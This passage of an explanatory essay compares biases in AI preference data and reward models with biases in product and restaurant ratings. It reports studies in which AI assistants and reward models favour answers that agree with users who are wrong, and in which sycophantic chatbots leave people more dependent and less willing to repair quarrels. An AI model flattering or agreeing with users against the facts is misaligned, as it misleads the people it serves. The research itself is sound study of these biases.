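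Vague answers touch on many aspects of a topic without saying much about any of them. One request was about how researchers had studied generating clarifying questions. The specific answer described the shift to particular kinds of language model, while the vague one used headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges". The human judges preferred the specific answer, but the reward models scored the vague one higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

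The judges here were experts who had designed the experiment. Ordinary users might be more impressed by a broad overview. If so, the reward models' ratings would be closer to those of the people who supply most votes than the experiment suggests.

### Confident tone

To test whether reward models penalise doubt, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and left others as plain statements. In their view, a reward model that can answer the question should rank the four possible combinations like this:

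correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. Hedging should slightly lower a correct answer's score but raise a wrong answer's, because it warns the reader. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

This experiment involved no human raters, and people's own votes are less consistent. Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of paid comparisons. On Reddit, where the votes are users' upvotes, giving a definitive answer raised the chance by 8 points. But in PRISM, a dataset whose participants were encouraged to discuss contentious topics such as abortion, asserting a definitive opinion lowered it by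 8 points, and refusing to express any opinion lowered it by 14.

The HH-RLHF result combines saying "I'm not sure" before giving a best guess, which is candid, with repeatedly asking questions, which may just be unhelpful. Annotators who penalised the repeated questions could have taught a reward model to penalise candid uncertainty as well. None of these numbers shows whether a confident tone also stops raters noticing factual errors, because measuring that requires checking the facts separately.

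### Sycophancy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured an answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. Later researchers have used "sycophancy" to refer to several different things, which explains some of the apparent conflicts between their results.

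Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour a wrong answer when the user suggests it. They used only questions on which a model had given the right answer its highest score. After they added the user's suggestion, the five models favoured the wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. The rate for one of the strong, newer models was 58.3%.

The rewriting experiment tested whether agreeable phrasing makes an answer more attractive. Human raters chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it less often. Three commercial chatbots acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human annotators with chatbots could therefore introduce a bias that the people in this experiment didn't show.

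*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people seeking advice about a quarrel. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their actions or sided with the readers. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

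Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who had used the critical one. These two effects did not differ significantly between replies in a warm, human-like style and replies in a neutral one, so they came from the endorsement rather than the tone.

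The researchers did not include a neutral reply for comparison because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply. Participants who saw both side by side, as in a preference vote, might have noticed what the flattering one left out.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for sycophancy in actual preference votes. They had an AI model grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's view and whether that view was valid. The "gap" below is how much more often voters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

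| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless, because people often favored agreement when the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was largest, at 23.4 points, when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, it was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim.

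The Arena figure is consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which also concerned people who had behaved badly towards someone else. The difference between datasets could come from the answers or the voters. Arena usually compares two different models, whereas all of Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to express diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that Arena visitors pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may approach the task with values in mind.

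### How a weak preference becomes a strong reward

The best evidence against blaming the raters is their own votes. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) analysed HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 answer pairs. The chosen answers were on average only 16 characters, or about three words, longer than the rejected ones. Being chosen had a correlation of about 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with polite expressions. Squaring the first correlation shows that sentiment accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in choices.

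These averages can hide preferences that depend on the request. If people want long explanations of tax law and short replies to greetings, the two preferences partly cancel out in the average, even though length matters in both cases. The same dataset showed a preference for agreeable answers, which counting polite expressions would not reveal. Weak features can also be useful together. When Oprea and Bâra gave their best reward model explicit measures of length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the request, its ability to separate chosen from rejected answers rose from 0.74 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Adding length alone raised it only to 0.77.

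The contrast between weak human tendencies and strong rewards also appears in the rewriting experiment. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. On these pairs, people slightly disliked the features that the reward model favored, so exaggeration of human preferences only partly explains the contrast. A reward model can acquire a preference that its annotators don't have if it learns from answers in which the feature accompanies something they do want.

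In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request, so the annotators were penalising irrelevance. A reward model might instead learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it. Similarly, if most users in a dataset make valid claims, annotators will rightly prefer answers that agree, and the reward model may learn to favour agreement in general.

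Fein and colleagues found two more biases that raters would be unlikely to give as reasons for their scores. Reward models scored the same answer differently depending on its position in a list of options, which changed their accuracy by 2% to 28%. They also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. The correlation between resemblance and score averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

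Preferences that voters really hold need a different response. In Arena votes, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. The reward model had learned what voters wanted. Movva and colleagues overruled the voters by reversing their votes in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, which raised a reward model's accuracy on safety tests from 8.9% to 46.2% without harming its other results.

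### Removing a feature from a reward model

To correct their reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added it to the rejected answer and trained the models further to keep preferring the other one. With 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was clear for technical wording and vagueness, but for length it was too small to distinguish from chance. Disagreement rose slightly for formatting and sycophancy, because the reward models had not been favouring either more than people did.

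Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal calculations without retraining it. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists for verbose answers and for concise ones, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *p*, that stands for verbosity. They then removed the part of each answer's representation that lies along it:

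corrected *h* = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

With α = 1, the correction removes all of that part. For example, if *p* and *h* have only two numbers each, with *p* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 10), then *p* · *h* = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The correction subtracts 11*p* = (6.6, 8.8) from *h*, which leaves (−1.6, 1.2). The reward model then computes its score from this result.

The correction cut the older reward model's correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067. Newer models had the opposite error, penalising long answers, and the correction reduced that too. It also reduced the penalty for hedging. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. The statistical test rules out a loss of five points or more, but not a smaller one.

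The right strength of correction depends on the reward model. Fein and colleagues attached labels of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well the labels each reward model preferred matched its accuracy. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for one model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for another. The second model's preference for confident labels had contained real information, which the correction removed.

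The method did not work for sycophancy. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. Agreement is good or bad depending on whether the user is correct, and no single direction inside the reward model separated the two cases.

### Counterparts in product reviews

A confident tone may create a halo effect, in which a reader who likes the assured manner also judges the facts more favourably. Attractive formatting could work like attractive packaging, although it can also make an answer easier to use. The stated source of an answer can act like a familiar brand name. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues rated the quality of an AI-written reply about 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when they were told it came from a person.

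Length, technical wording and vagueness are harder to match to biases in product reviews. A reader who can't easily judge an answer's accuracy may take its length as a sign of thoroughness, much as a buyer might take a kettle's weight as a sign that it will last. Marking down a kettle for late delivery is a different kind of error, because delivery, unlike weight, isn't a property of the kettle.

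A sycophantic chatbot can agree with both sides of the same quarrel in separate conversations and get a high rating from each. Manufactured goods have no close counterpart to this, because a kettle is the same for every buyer. Restaurant service is more similar, since a waiter can flatter a diner and get a better rating for the food.

Delivery, price and weather have little effect on preference votes, because one person judges both answers under the same conditions. They could still affect a thumbs-down button, which a user might press out of annoyance at a slow connection or an expensive subscription. A shop can record the delivery date and analyse it separately from the product, but the features that sway preference votes are part of the answer itself. A developer who wants to remove one first has to decide how much of it users are better off without.

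## When is a feature that people like part of quality?

Whether a feature is part of quality depends on what the rating is for, and developers need to settle this before they decide how much of the feature to remove. A one-star rating for a kettle that arrived late misleads someone choosing between two kettles, who wants to know which one works better. But it helps someone choosing between two sellers of the same kettle, because prompt delivery is part of what they are paying for.

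Headings in an AI answer raise the same difficulty. They help someone repairing a tap from a 20-step guide find their place each time they look back, but they add nothing to a short message of condolence. Movva and colleagues measured the advantage of such formatting as an average over all sorts of requests, so subtracting the whole effect would also subtract any benefit the headings gave the person repairing the tap.

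### Star ratings and laboratory tests

Product researchers have argued for a decade about what counts as quality, and the argument began partly with the purchase of a car seat. Bart de Langhe, a marketing professor, was choosing between a $300 seat from a well-known brand and a $50 seat from a brand he didn't know. He bought the expensive one because its online reviews were largely positive. TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy?* (2019) describes how he later found that the magazine *Consumer Reports* had scored it well below the $50 seat for crash protection and ease of use.

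That purchase led to de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein's *Navigating by the stars* (2016), the large comparison of Amazon ratings with the magazine's scores. The researchers chose 120 categories in which buyers broadly agree on what is better, including bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors. Everyone wants a smoke alarm to detect smoke, so differences in taste should matter less than they would for novels or perfume.

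When two products were compared, the one with more stars had the higher test score only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). Even when the ratings differed by more than one star, the higher-rated product scored higher in tests only about 65% of the time, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*. *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) reports the same weak link between star ratings and test scores.

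Some of the mismatch is random noise. Star ratings and test scores agreed more closely for products with many ratings, but many products had few. Shoppers relied on the average rating just as heavily when it came from only a handful of people.

Expensive products and premium brands also got more stars than their test scores would predict, and noise does not explain this. Price and reputation may have impressed the raters, which would be a halo effect. Or the expensive products may have been better in ways that the magazine doesn't score, such as a quieter motor or a nicer finish. Comparing stars with test scores can't separate the two explanations, because a real advantage that the tests miss would also look like bias.

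The finding is also compatible with the evidence that raters are harsher on expensive products. Raising the price of a particular camera can lower its rating, even though expensive cameras also tend to have famous names and better finishes.

### The replies

The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three commentaries on the study. *Imperfect Progress* (Simonson, 2016) called its conclusions overstated, arguing that shoppers decide for themselves how to combine user reviews with other sources and that only a small minority consult *Consumer Reports*. According to *Cultures of Consumer Information* (Nøjgaard, 2023), a doctoral thesis that reviews the debate, Simonson also suspected that testing organisations overemphasise product differences that hardly affect users.

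Winer and Fader argued that user reviews supplement expert reviews rather than replace them. If they are right, laboratory scores are not the only valid standard for judging user ratings, and ratings that match them poorly aren't necessarily flawed. If the two agreed perfectly, a shopper who had seen one would learn nothing from the other. But random numbers would also match the laboratory scores poorly, so defenders of star ratings have to show that the ratings contain information that the laboratory tests miss and that somebody finds useful.

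Resale prices partly test whether owners' star ratings captured comfort or durability that the laboratory missed. If they did, used products with more stars should sell for more. They did not, and The Fiscal Times reports that *Consumer Reports* scores predicted prices better. This is evidence against the star ratings, but it isn't decisive, because people buying a used car seat may have read *Consumer Reports* themselves and can't judge the seat's comfort from a photograph.

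Kozinets, who wrote the remaining commentary, denied that there is any universal standard of true quality against which to measure bias. In *Star wars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) agreed that they had covered only a small part of what consumers experience. But they maintained that objective performance matters and that Winer and Fader had misunderstood their aim. De Langhe and colleagues were complaining that shoppers trust stars too much as evidence of performance. That complaint survives most of the criticism. A parent who takes stars as a guide to a car seat's crash protection is still making a mistake, even if they are an excellent guide to how pleased other parents are with the seat.

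### Laboratory scores contain judgements too

Nøjgaard interviewed Amazon reviewers and the test managers of THINK, a Danish consumer organisation. Both groups said they rate how well a product functions, but the testers compare products with each other and leave price and advertising out of the score, while the reviewers compare a product with what they expected of it, so price and advertising count. One reviewer would give Apple four stars for beautiful packaging and easy set-up, because people expect that from Apple, and give a less celebrated brand five stars for a product that surprised him. Another took a star off headphones with excellent sound because they hurt after two hours and the advertisements had shown people wearing them in an office.

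THINK's own scores depend on the testers' judgment as well as on measurements. The testers look for a crash speed at which car seats perform differently, because every seat breaks in a violent enough crash and survives a gentle one. They sometimes give more weight to the measurements that best separate the products. For some dangers, such as parts that can trap a finger, they cap the overall score so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for the hazard. They wait to score new features, such as an electric toothbrush's "smart" assistant, until enough rival products have them.

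THINK gives a car seat's ease of use the same weight as its crash safety, which puzzles many of its members. It does so because a seat protects a child poorly if the parents install it wrongly. The University of Colorado Boulder lists users' own mistakes among the things that distort star ratings, along with the product's looks and the rater's mood. But if a design makes a mistake likely, the mistake is information about the product. Layout can matter in an AI answer in the same way, because a correct warning doesn't help a reader who never finds it.

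### A definition of an irrelevant feature

AI researchers have tried to draw the line mathematically. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a feature as spurious if, once the request and the answer's other features are known, it gives no further information about the true reward. The true reward is how good the answer really is, as opposed to the score that a reward model gives it. In symbols, a feature *f* is spurious if

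E[true reward | request, other features, *f*] = E[true reward | request, other features]

where E means the average over a chosen collection of answers.

Suppose one person asks how to descale a kettle and another asks for the boiling point of water at sea level in Celsius, and developers collect 100 short and 100 long answers to each question. Every boiling-point answer correctly gives 100 degrees and deserves 8 out of 10, whether or not it adds a paragraph on the history of thermometers. The descaling answers deserve 8 if they include every step and 4 if they leave any out.

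| Descaling answers | With every step | With steps missing | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short | 25 | 75 | 5 |
| 100 long | 75 | 25 | 7 |

In answers about the boiling point, extra length is padding and doesn't predict quality. Long answers about descaling are better by two points on average, so length does help predict quality there. If the developers also record whether each answer includes every step, length adds no further information, because complete answers deserve 8 and incomplete ones deserve 4, whatever their length.

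Length therefore counts as relevant or spurious depending on what else the developers have measured. A team that records only length and tone will conclude that length is part of quality, because length is a proxy for the steps the team didn't record. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may class length as relevant for this reason. Their classification also applies to all requests together. If length is informative for questions about descaling but useless for questions about boiling points, it counts as relevant overall. A developer who then doesn't change the reward for length will get padded answers about boiling points.

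A feature can also be relevant to quality because it makes an answer worse. If readers resent the history of thermometers and the padded answers deserve only 7, length again gives information about true reward, because the padding makes those answers worse.

A uniform penalty on length can overcorrect. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted reward for every extra word or piece of a word while training a small language model, its answers got shorter, but it got worse at open-ended trivia questions.

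Votes alone can't show which features are spurious. If nearly every complete answer in a dataset is also long, a reward model that scores completeness and one that scores length will predict the votes about equally well, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't help. Developers can find out which feature affects the votes by changing one feature and leaving the rest alone, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Otherwise, they need some independent way of finding the true reward.

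### Ratings that may not express a preference

The definition assumes that each answer has a true reward. Ratings can reveal that reward only if the people giving them have an opinion about the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often don't have one, and divide responses into four kinds. The examples below are ratings out of 100 that the same person gave to the same answer on different occasions.

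| Kind of response | What happens | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no opinion but has to enter something | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether a celebrity is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
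| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task, or the task is faulty | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the request | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, perhaps not yet a settled one | 63 and 85 for an answer agreeing that a good person can't lead an insurrection | Train on it |

The examples come from PRISM, the dataset of conversations that included contentious topics. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. They looked only at ratings that had changed, so the results don't show that most ratings lack a real opinion behind them. They also classified the cases partly by topic, treating a greeting as something nobody could have a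 real opinion about, but an annotator who had seen the same greeting several times that day might have one.

In their other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests would be. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reacting to the wording, though some may not have understood it.

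Inconsistent annotators also changed the results in PluriHarms, where removing them flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. For example, if three annotators call a request harmful and four call it harmless, dropping two inconsistent annotators from the four changes the verdict to harmful. The more consistent half of the annotators gave higher harm ratings than the other half.

This shows that the label depends on whose ratings the developers count, but not that the consistent annotators are right. They may have thought harder about harm, but the scale may also explain part of the gap, because someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. They found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that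 annotators' demographics and politics barely predicted it, so screening people in advance would probably not help much.

### What consistency checks cannot detect

Suppose someone who has just lost their job asks an AI for help. One answer explains the rules on unemployment benefit, another offers sympathy, and a third identifies the form to fill in on Monday. Three annotators each choose a different answer as the most "helpful" because they understand the word differently. Each would make the same choice again a month later, so checking whether each annotator is consistent over time would not reveal this difference.

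How developers should handle such a disagreement depends on its cause. If the annotators want different things from an AI, a developer could give each of them a different style of answer. If they only understand "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators what they took the question to mean, or using differential item functioning, a statistical method that compares people from different groups who answer related questions alike. If they still answer one question differently, they probably understand it differently.

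Consistency checks don't detect steady bias. An annotator who always prefers the more confident answer will prefer it again next month and under any wording of the question, so their ratings will be consistent without measuring accuracy.

### Choosing a criterion

Expert tests work best for qualities that users can't see for themselves. Parents can't learn from ordinary use how a car seat behaves in a crash, and few patients can tell that an AI's medical answer has left out a dangerous drug interaction. But experts don't test everything that matters. THINK would like to know how long washing machines last, but it would have to load and unload them as a household does for so long that the model may be leaving the shops before the results arrive. AI developers have a similar problem, because users may have moved on to the next model by the time an expert review comes out.

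Correctness is easier to verify when a program can do the checking, and verifying it leaves less to the judge's taste. A check would have caught the cake-pan answer at once. Researchers rely on the same idea when they check leaderboard rankings against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. But checking correctness doesn't measure whether anyone could follow the answer, and a condolence message has no correct version to check against. Shoppers seem to recognise a similar difference between purchases. Dai, Chan and Mogilner (2018) found that people's belief in an objective standard of quality varies with the type of purchase, and that this affects how willing they are to rely on reviews.

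What happens after an answer can show whether it worked. If a repair guide stops a tap leaking, it was good enough, whatever the user thought of its style. The behaviour companies can record most easily is less informative. Sales are a poor check on star ratings because shoppers see the stars before they buy. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery encourages return visits, so these are a poor check on AI answers too. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to give answers that comfort patients at the time rather than help them later. To detect that, a developer would have to track patients' health rather than their use of the app.

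For tone, tact and layout, the best available criterion may be the rater's own judgement after reflection. A developer could show the cake-pan voter the areas of the two pans and ask again. If the voter switches, the first vote did not express a preference for confident errors. This method only catches mistakes that people can recognise once they see the evidence, and reflection can create an opinion as well as reveal one. Reflection can also start from a distorted view. If a sycophantic chatbot has convinced someone that they were right in a quarrel, asking them to reconsider its advice might only confirm their high opinion of it. Showing them a critical reply as well would be a fairer test.

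These criteria can give different results, and the difference may help a developer decide whether to reward a feature. A developer could give the tap-repair guide with headings to a random half of users and the same text without headings to the rest, then count how many finish the repair and how long they take. If headings win votes but don't help anyone fix a tap, the developer has good reason to stop rewarding them in repair guides. If they do help, the votes were right, and a correction for formatting would make the guides worse.

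## Does asking about each attribute separately keep ratings on target?

If people use one score to express several opinions, asking them for a separate score for each attribute can improve the scores for those attributes. Restaurant sites do this for food and service, and some AI developers ask annotators to do it for accuracy and clarity. But the extra questions can also make the overall score less accurate, and they don't help a rater who didn't notice an error.

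### TripAdvisor's new questions

Until January 2009, the travel site TripAdvisor asked diners for one overall score for each restaurant. It then added optional questions about food, service, atmosphere and value. Yelp kept its single score. *The Value of Multidimensional Rating Systems* (Chen, Hong and Liu, 2018) used Yelp as a comparison to estimate how TripAdvisor's ratings would have changed without the new questions.

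Comparing TripAdvisor's ratings before and after the change would not be enough, because the restaurants themselves might have improved. The researchers therefore followed the same restaurants on both sites and subtracted one change from the other:

effect = (TripAdvisor after − TripAdvisor before) − (Yelp after − Yelp before)

Suppose a restaurant's average rises from 4.00 to 4.20 on TripAdvisor and from 4.00 to 4.05 on Yelp. The method treats 0.05 of the TripAdvisor rise as real improvement and attributes the other 0.15 to the new questions. It assumes that nothing else affected ratings on one site but not the other.

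*Exploring the Mechanisms of Information Sharing* (Liu, 2018), a doctoral thesis by one of the three researchers, gives results for 1,207 New York restaurants. The new questions raised TripAdvisor's overall ratings by about 0.15 stars. Before the change, a restaurant's ratings tended to fall on both sites as it collected more reviews. Afterwards, they kept falling on Yelp but rose on TripAdvisor.

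The researchers think attribute scores help diners choose. Someone who cares most about service may choose a restaurant that earned its 4.5 stars for its food, and be disappointed. Separate scores let that person pick a restaurant with good service, enjoy the meal more and rate it higher. In two randomised experiments, Chen, Hong and Liu found that attribute scores helped people find products that suited them and made them more confident in their choices.

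The new form could also have raised ratings by changing how people score a meal, even if they enjoyed it no more than before. The researchers tested this by having people read four reviews of a restaurant and rate it on one of the two forms. They found no significant difference. Schneider, Weinmann and colleagues (2020), in *When the Stars Shine Too Bright*, object that people in this test were in effect summarising others' opinions, which is different from rating their own meal. They add that only about 40% of American adults consult a rating site before going to a restaurant, so better choices could explain only part of the rise.

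### Overall scores that follow the questions

Schneider and colleagues ran seven experiments in which participants didn't see each other's ratings, so they couldn't have used them to make better choices. Some participants gave only an overall score out of nine, while others also scored several attributes. The table shows the experiments in which the attribute questions came first.

| What people rated | Overall score alone | Average attribute score | Overall score after attribute questions |
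|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary restaurant, 4 attributes | 6.23 | 7.17 | 6.75 |
| Imaginary restaurant, 5 attributes | 6.44 | 7.13 | 6.84 |
| Imaginary restaurant, 10 attributes | 6.44 | 6.64 | 6.58 |
| Short film *Canhead* | 5.87 | 6.68 | 6.02 |
| Short film *Xiao Xiao* | 5.72 | 5.05 | 4.69 |
| Students' own university | 6.15 | 6.65 | 6.87 |

The overall score always moved in the direction of the attribute scores, although the changes for *Canhead* and the ten-attribute restaurant were too small to distinguish from chance. Schneider and colleagues think that people base an overall judgement on whatever comes to mind most easily, and that answering a question about the food brings the food to mind.

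On this account, whoever chooses the questions also influences the overall score. Viewers of *Xiao Xiao*, a two-minute cartoon in which stick figures fight, rated its streaming quality 7.14 and its story 3.18. In a further experiment with 847 people, viewers rated the film 5.70 overall when the form left out the story and 4.95 when it left out the streaming quality.

A longer list should reduce this influence by covering more of what matters to people. The ten-attribute result fits that prediction, but the test was fairly weak. The list included minor attributes such as opening hours and years in business, and its average happened to be close to the overall score people gave without prompting. A different list of ten attributes might have been less balanced.

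Long lists also take more effort to fill in. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.7 million hotel reviews in *The value of rating diversity within multidimensional rating system*, and note that guests tend to save effort by giving every attribute the same score. A row of fours for cleanliness, location and service may therefore contain no more information than a single four. It could also come from a halo effect, or from a hotel that is equally good at all three.

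### Avoiding the same complaint twice

Katie Mehr and Joseph Simmons (2024) ran ten experiments on the same problem and offered a different explanation. In one, about 1,000 people imagined two restaurant meals, one good and one flawed. Half gave each meal only an overall rating, while the other half also rated the food, service, ambience and value. The extra questions raised the overall rating of the flawed meals by 0.30 stars out of five, but had no significant effect on the good ones. The result was almost the same for imaginary Airbnb stays.

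The effect also appeared when people rated something they had experienced. Mehr and Simmons asked 1,944 people to recall a flawed restaurant meal or taxi ride, such as one with a friendly but unsafe driver. Those who also rated attributes of the experience gave it 2.85 stars overall, while the others gave it 2.69. Visitors to an online gallery of three mediocre paintings and one bad one gave the gallery 3.43 stars if they also rated qualities such as originality, and 3.24 if they didn't.

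The extra questions may raise overall ratings by reminding people of what went well. If so, asking only about the good attributes should raise the overall rating most. Mehr and Simmons tested this by asking some people only about the good attributes of a flawed experience and others only about the bad ones. For restaurants, questions about the bad attributes raised the overall rating by 0.57 stars out of five, and questions about the good ones raised it by 0.22. For flights, dentists, bookcases and sneakers, which people rated out of ten, questions about the bad attributes raised it by 0.37, and questions about the good ones by a negligible 0.03.

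Mehr and Simmons conclude that people want to be truthful without being harsher than necessary. When a waiter is rude, a diner who can give only one score has to use it to report the rudeness. If the form also asks for a service score, the diner can complain there and rate the meal as a whole more generously.

A comment box did not have the same effect. It lowered the overall rating of flawed Airbnb stays by 0.25 stars, although this may be because more people abandoned the survey when they had to write a review. Perhaps people with a complaint want to record it as a number, since they expect companies to ignore what they write.

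To test which overall rating was more accurate, Mehr and Simmons asked 1,991 people to imagine a flawed restaurant meal and rate it out of ten. As a check on the rating, they also asked how likely people would be to go there and to recommend it to a friend. Adding attribute questions raised the average rating from 2.70 to 3.43, but both groups were equally reluctant to go, averaging about 1.7 on a nine-point scale.

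The overall ratings also predicted individual diners' intentions less well when the form included attribute questions. The correlation was 0.67 without those questions and 0.56 with them, so the share of variation in intentions that the ratings accounted for dropped from about 45% to 31%. These were stated intentions about an imaginary restaurant, so the loss in practice might be larger or smaller. The experiment also covered only flawed meals, and ratings from either form could still distinguish good restaurants from bad ones.

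### Which score does each form improve?

Extra questions lowered the score of *Xiao Xiao*. Mehr and Simmons suggest that the effect of such questions depends on whether people have already noticed the flaw. A diner already knows that the waiter was rude, so a question about service gives them somewhere to put that complaint. But few people watching stick figures fight are thinking about the plot, so a question about the story gives them a new complaint, which they then include in the overall score.

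This explanation is plausible, but Mehr and Simmons proposed it after seeing the results, and they say it needs testing. Schneider and colleagues' restaurant experiments don't show which of the two accounts is right. The imaginary restaurant had excellent food and service but poor surroundings, so people might have raised its overall score because the questions reminded them of the food or because they had already marked down the atmosphere. The ten-attribute version is slight evidence against Mehr and Simmons's explanation, because people could mark the restaurant down for both dirt and noise, yet they raised its overall score by only 0.14 points. But the margin of error allows for a rise of 0.40.

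Gal and Rucker's work on response substitution seems to support attribute questions, because a diner who can rate the service has less reason to take out their anger on the food. Mehr and Simmons point out that the two findings concern different scores. Service should affect the overall score but not the food score. Asking about service helps keep it out of the food score, but also reduces its effect on the overall score.

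A restaurant that wants to know what to fix should therefore ask about each attribute, while a site that wants to predict whether diners would go back should ask only for an overall rating. A site that wants both could show each form to a random half of its customers. Putting the overall question on an earlier page probably wouldn't be enough, because Mehr and Simmons found that overall ratings rose even when people only knew that attribute questions were coming. Rucker's advice to tell people in advance that they can add other thoughts may protect the food score, but announcing more rating questions could distort the overall score.

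The rise on TripAdvisor has several possible causes. If the new form added 0.3 stars to ratings of flawed meals and nothing to ratings of good ones, raising the average by 0.15 would require half of all ratings to come from people who had a flawed meal and answered the optional questions. That share seems too high for restaurants that averaged roughly four stars, so a reluctance to complain twice probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Better choices may also have contributed, as may questions that reminded diners of good food.

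### Replacing stars with thumbs

A platform can also change the scale. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Sora Jun, Tristan Botelho and colleagues studied a North American home-repair service that replaced five stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The study covered about 100,000 jobs and nearly 70,000 customer ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. Under the star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that white workers got top marks 86.9% of the time and non-white workers 83.4%.

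These small differences lowered non-white workers' pay, because the service used workers' average ratings to set their share of the revenue from later jobs. Non-white workers earned an estimated 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned. After the service switched to thumbs, without announcing it, the racial gap in top ratings almost disappeared. Among workers who joined after the switch, there was no racial difference in earnings for the same job.

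*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* argues that five stars leave customers to decide what separates good work from excellent work, and a slight prejudice can influence that decision. A customer who thinks the plumber did a good job has only one sensible answer on a two-point scale.

The prejudice may remain but be too slight to turn a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down, in which case it matters little to a worker whose pay depends on the rating. But a thumbs-up-or-down scale would also hide a real difference between a good plumber and an excellent one. The researchers reply that customers rarely used the extra detail of a five-star scale anyway, and Rice Business puts the share of five-star ratings at about 85%.

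The service changed the question as well as the scale, now asking customers whether they would use the worker again. In online experiments, the researchers told some participants using five stars to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Among participants with stronger racial bias, those who got this instruction rated non-white workers more favourably than those who didn't, which suggests that a clearer question can help even when the scale stays the same. The main study covered only men, so the result may not apply to women.

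For platforms that need more detail, the researchers suggest asking a yes-or-no question about each of several well-defined criteria. Many AI developers now assess AI responses in a similar way.

### Asking annotators directly about errors

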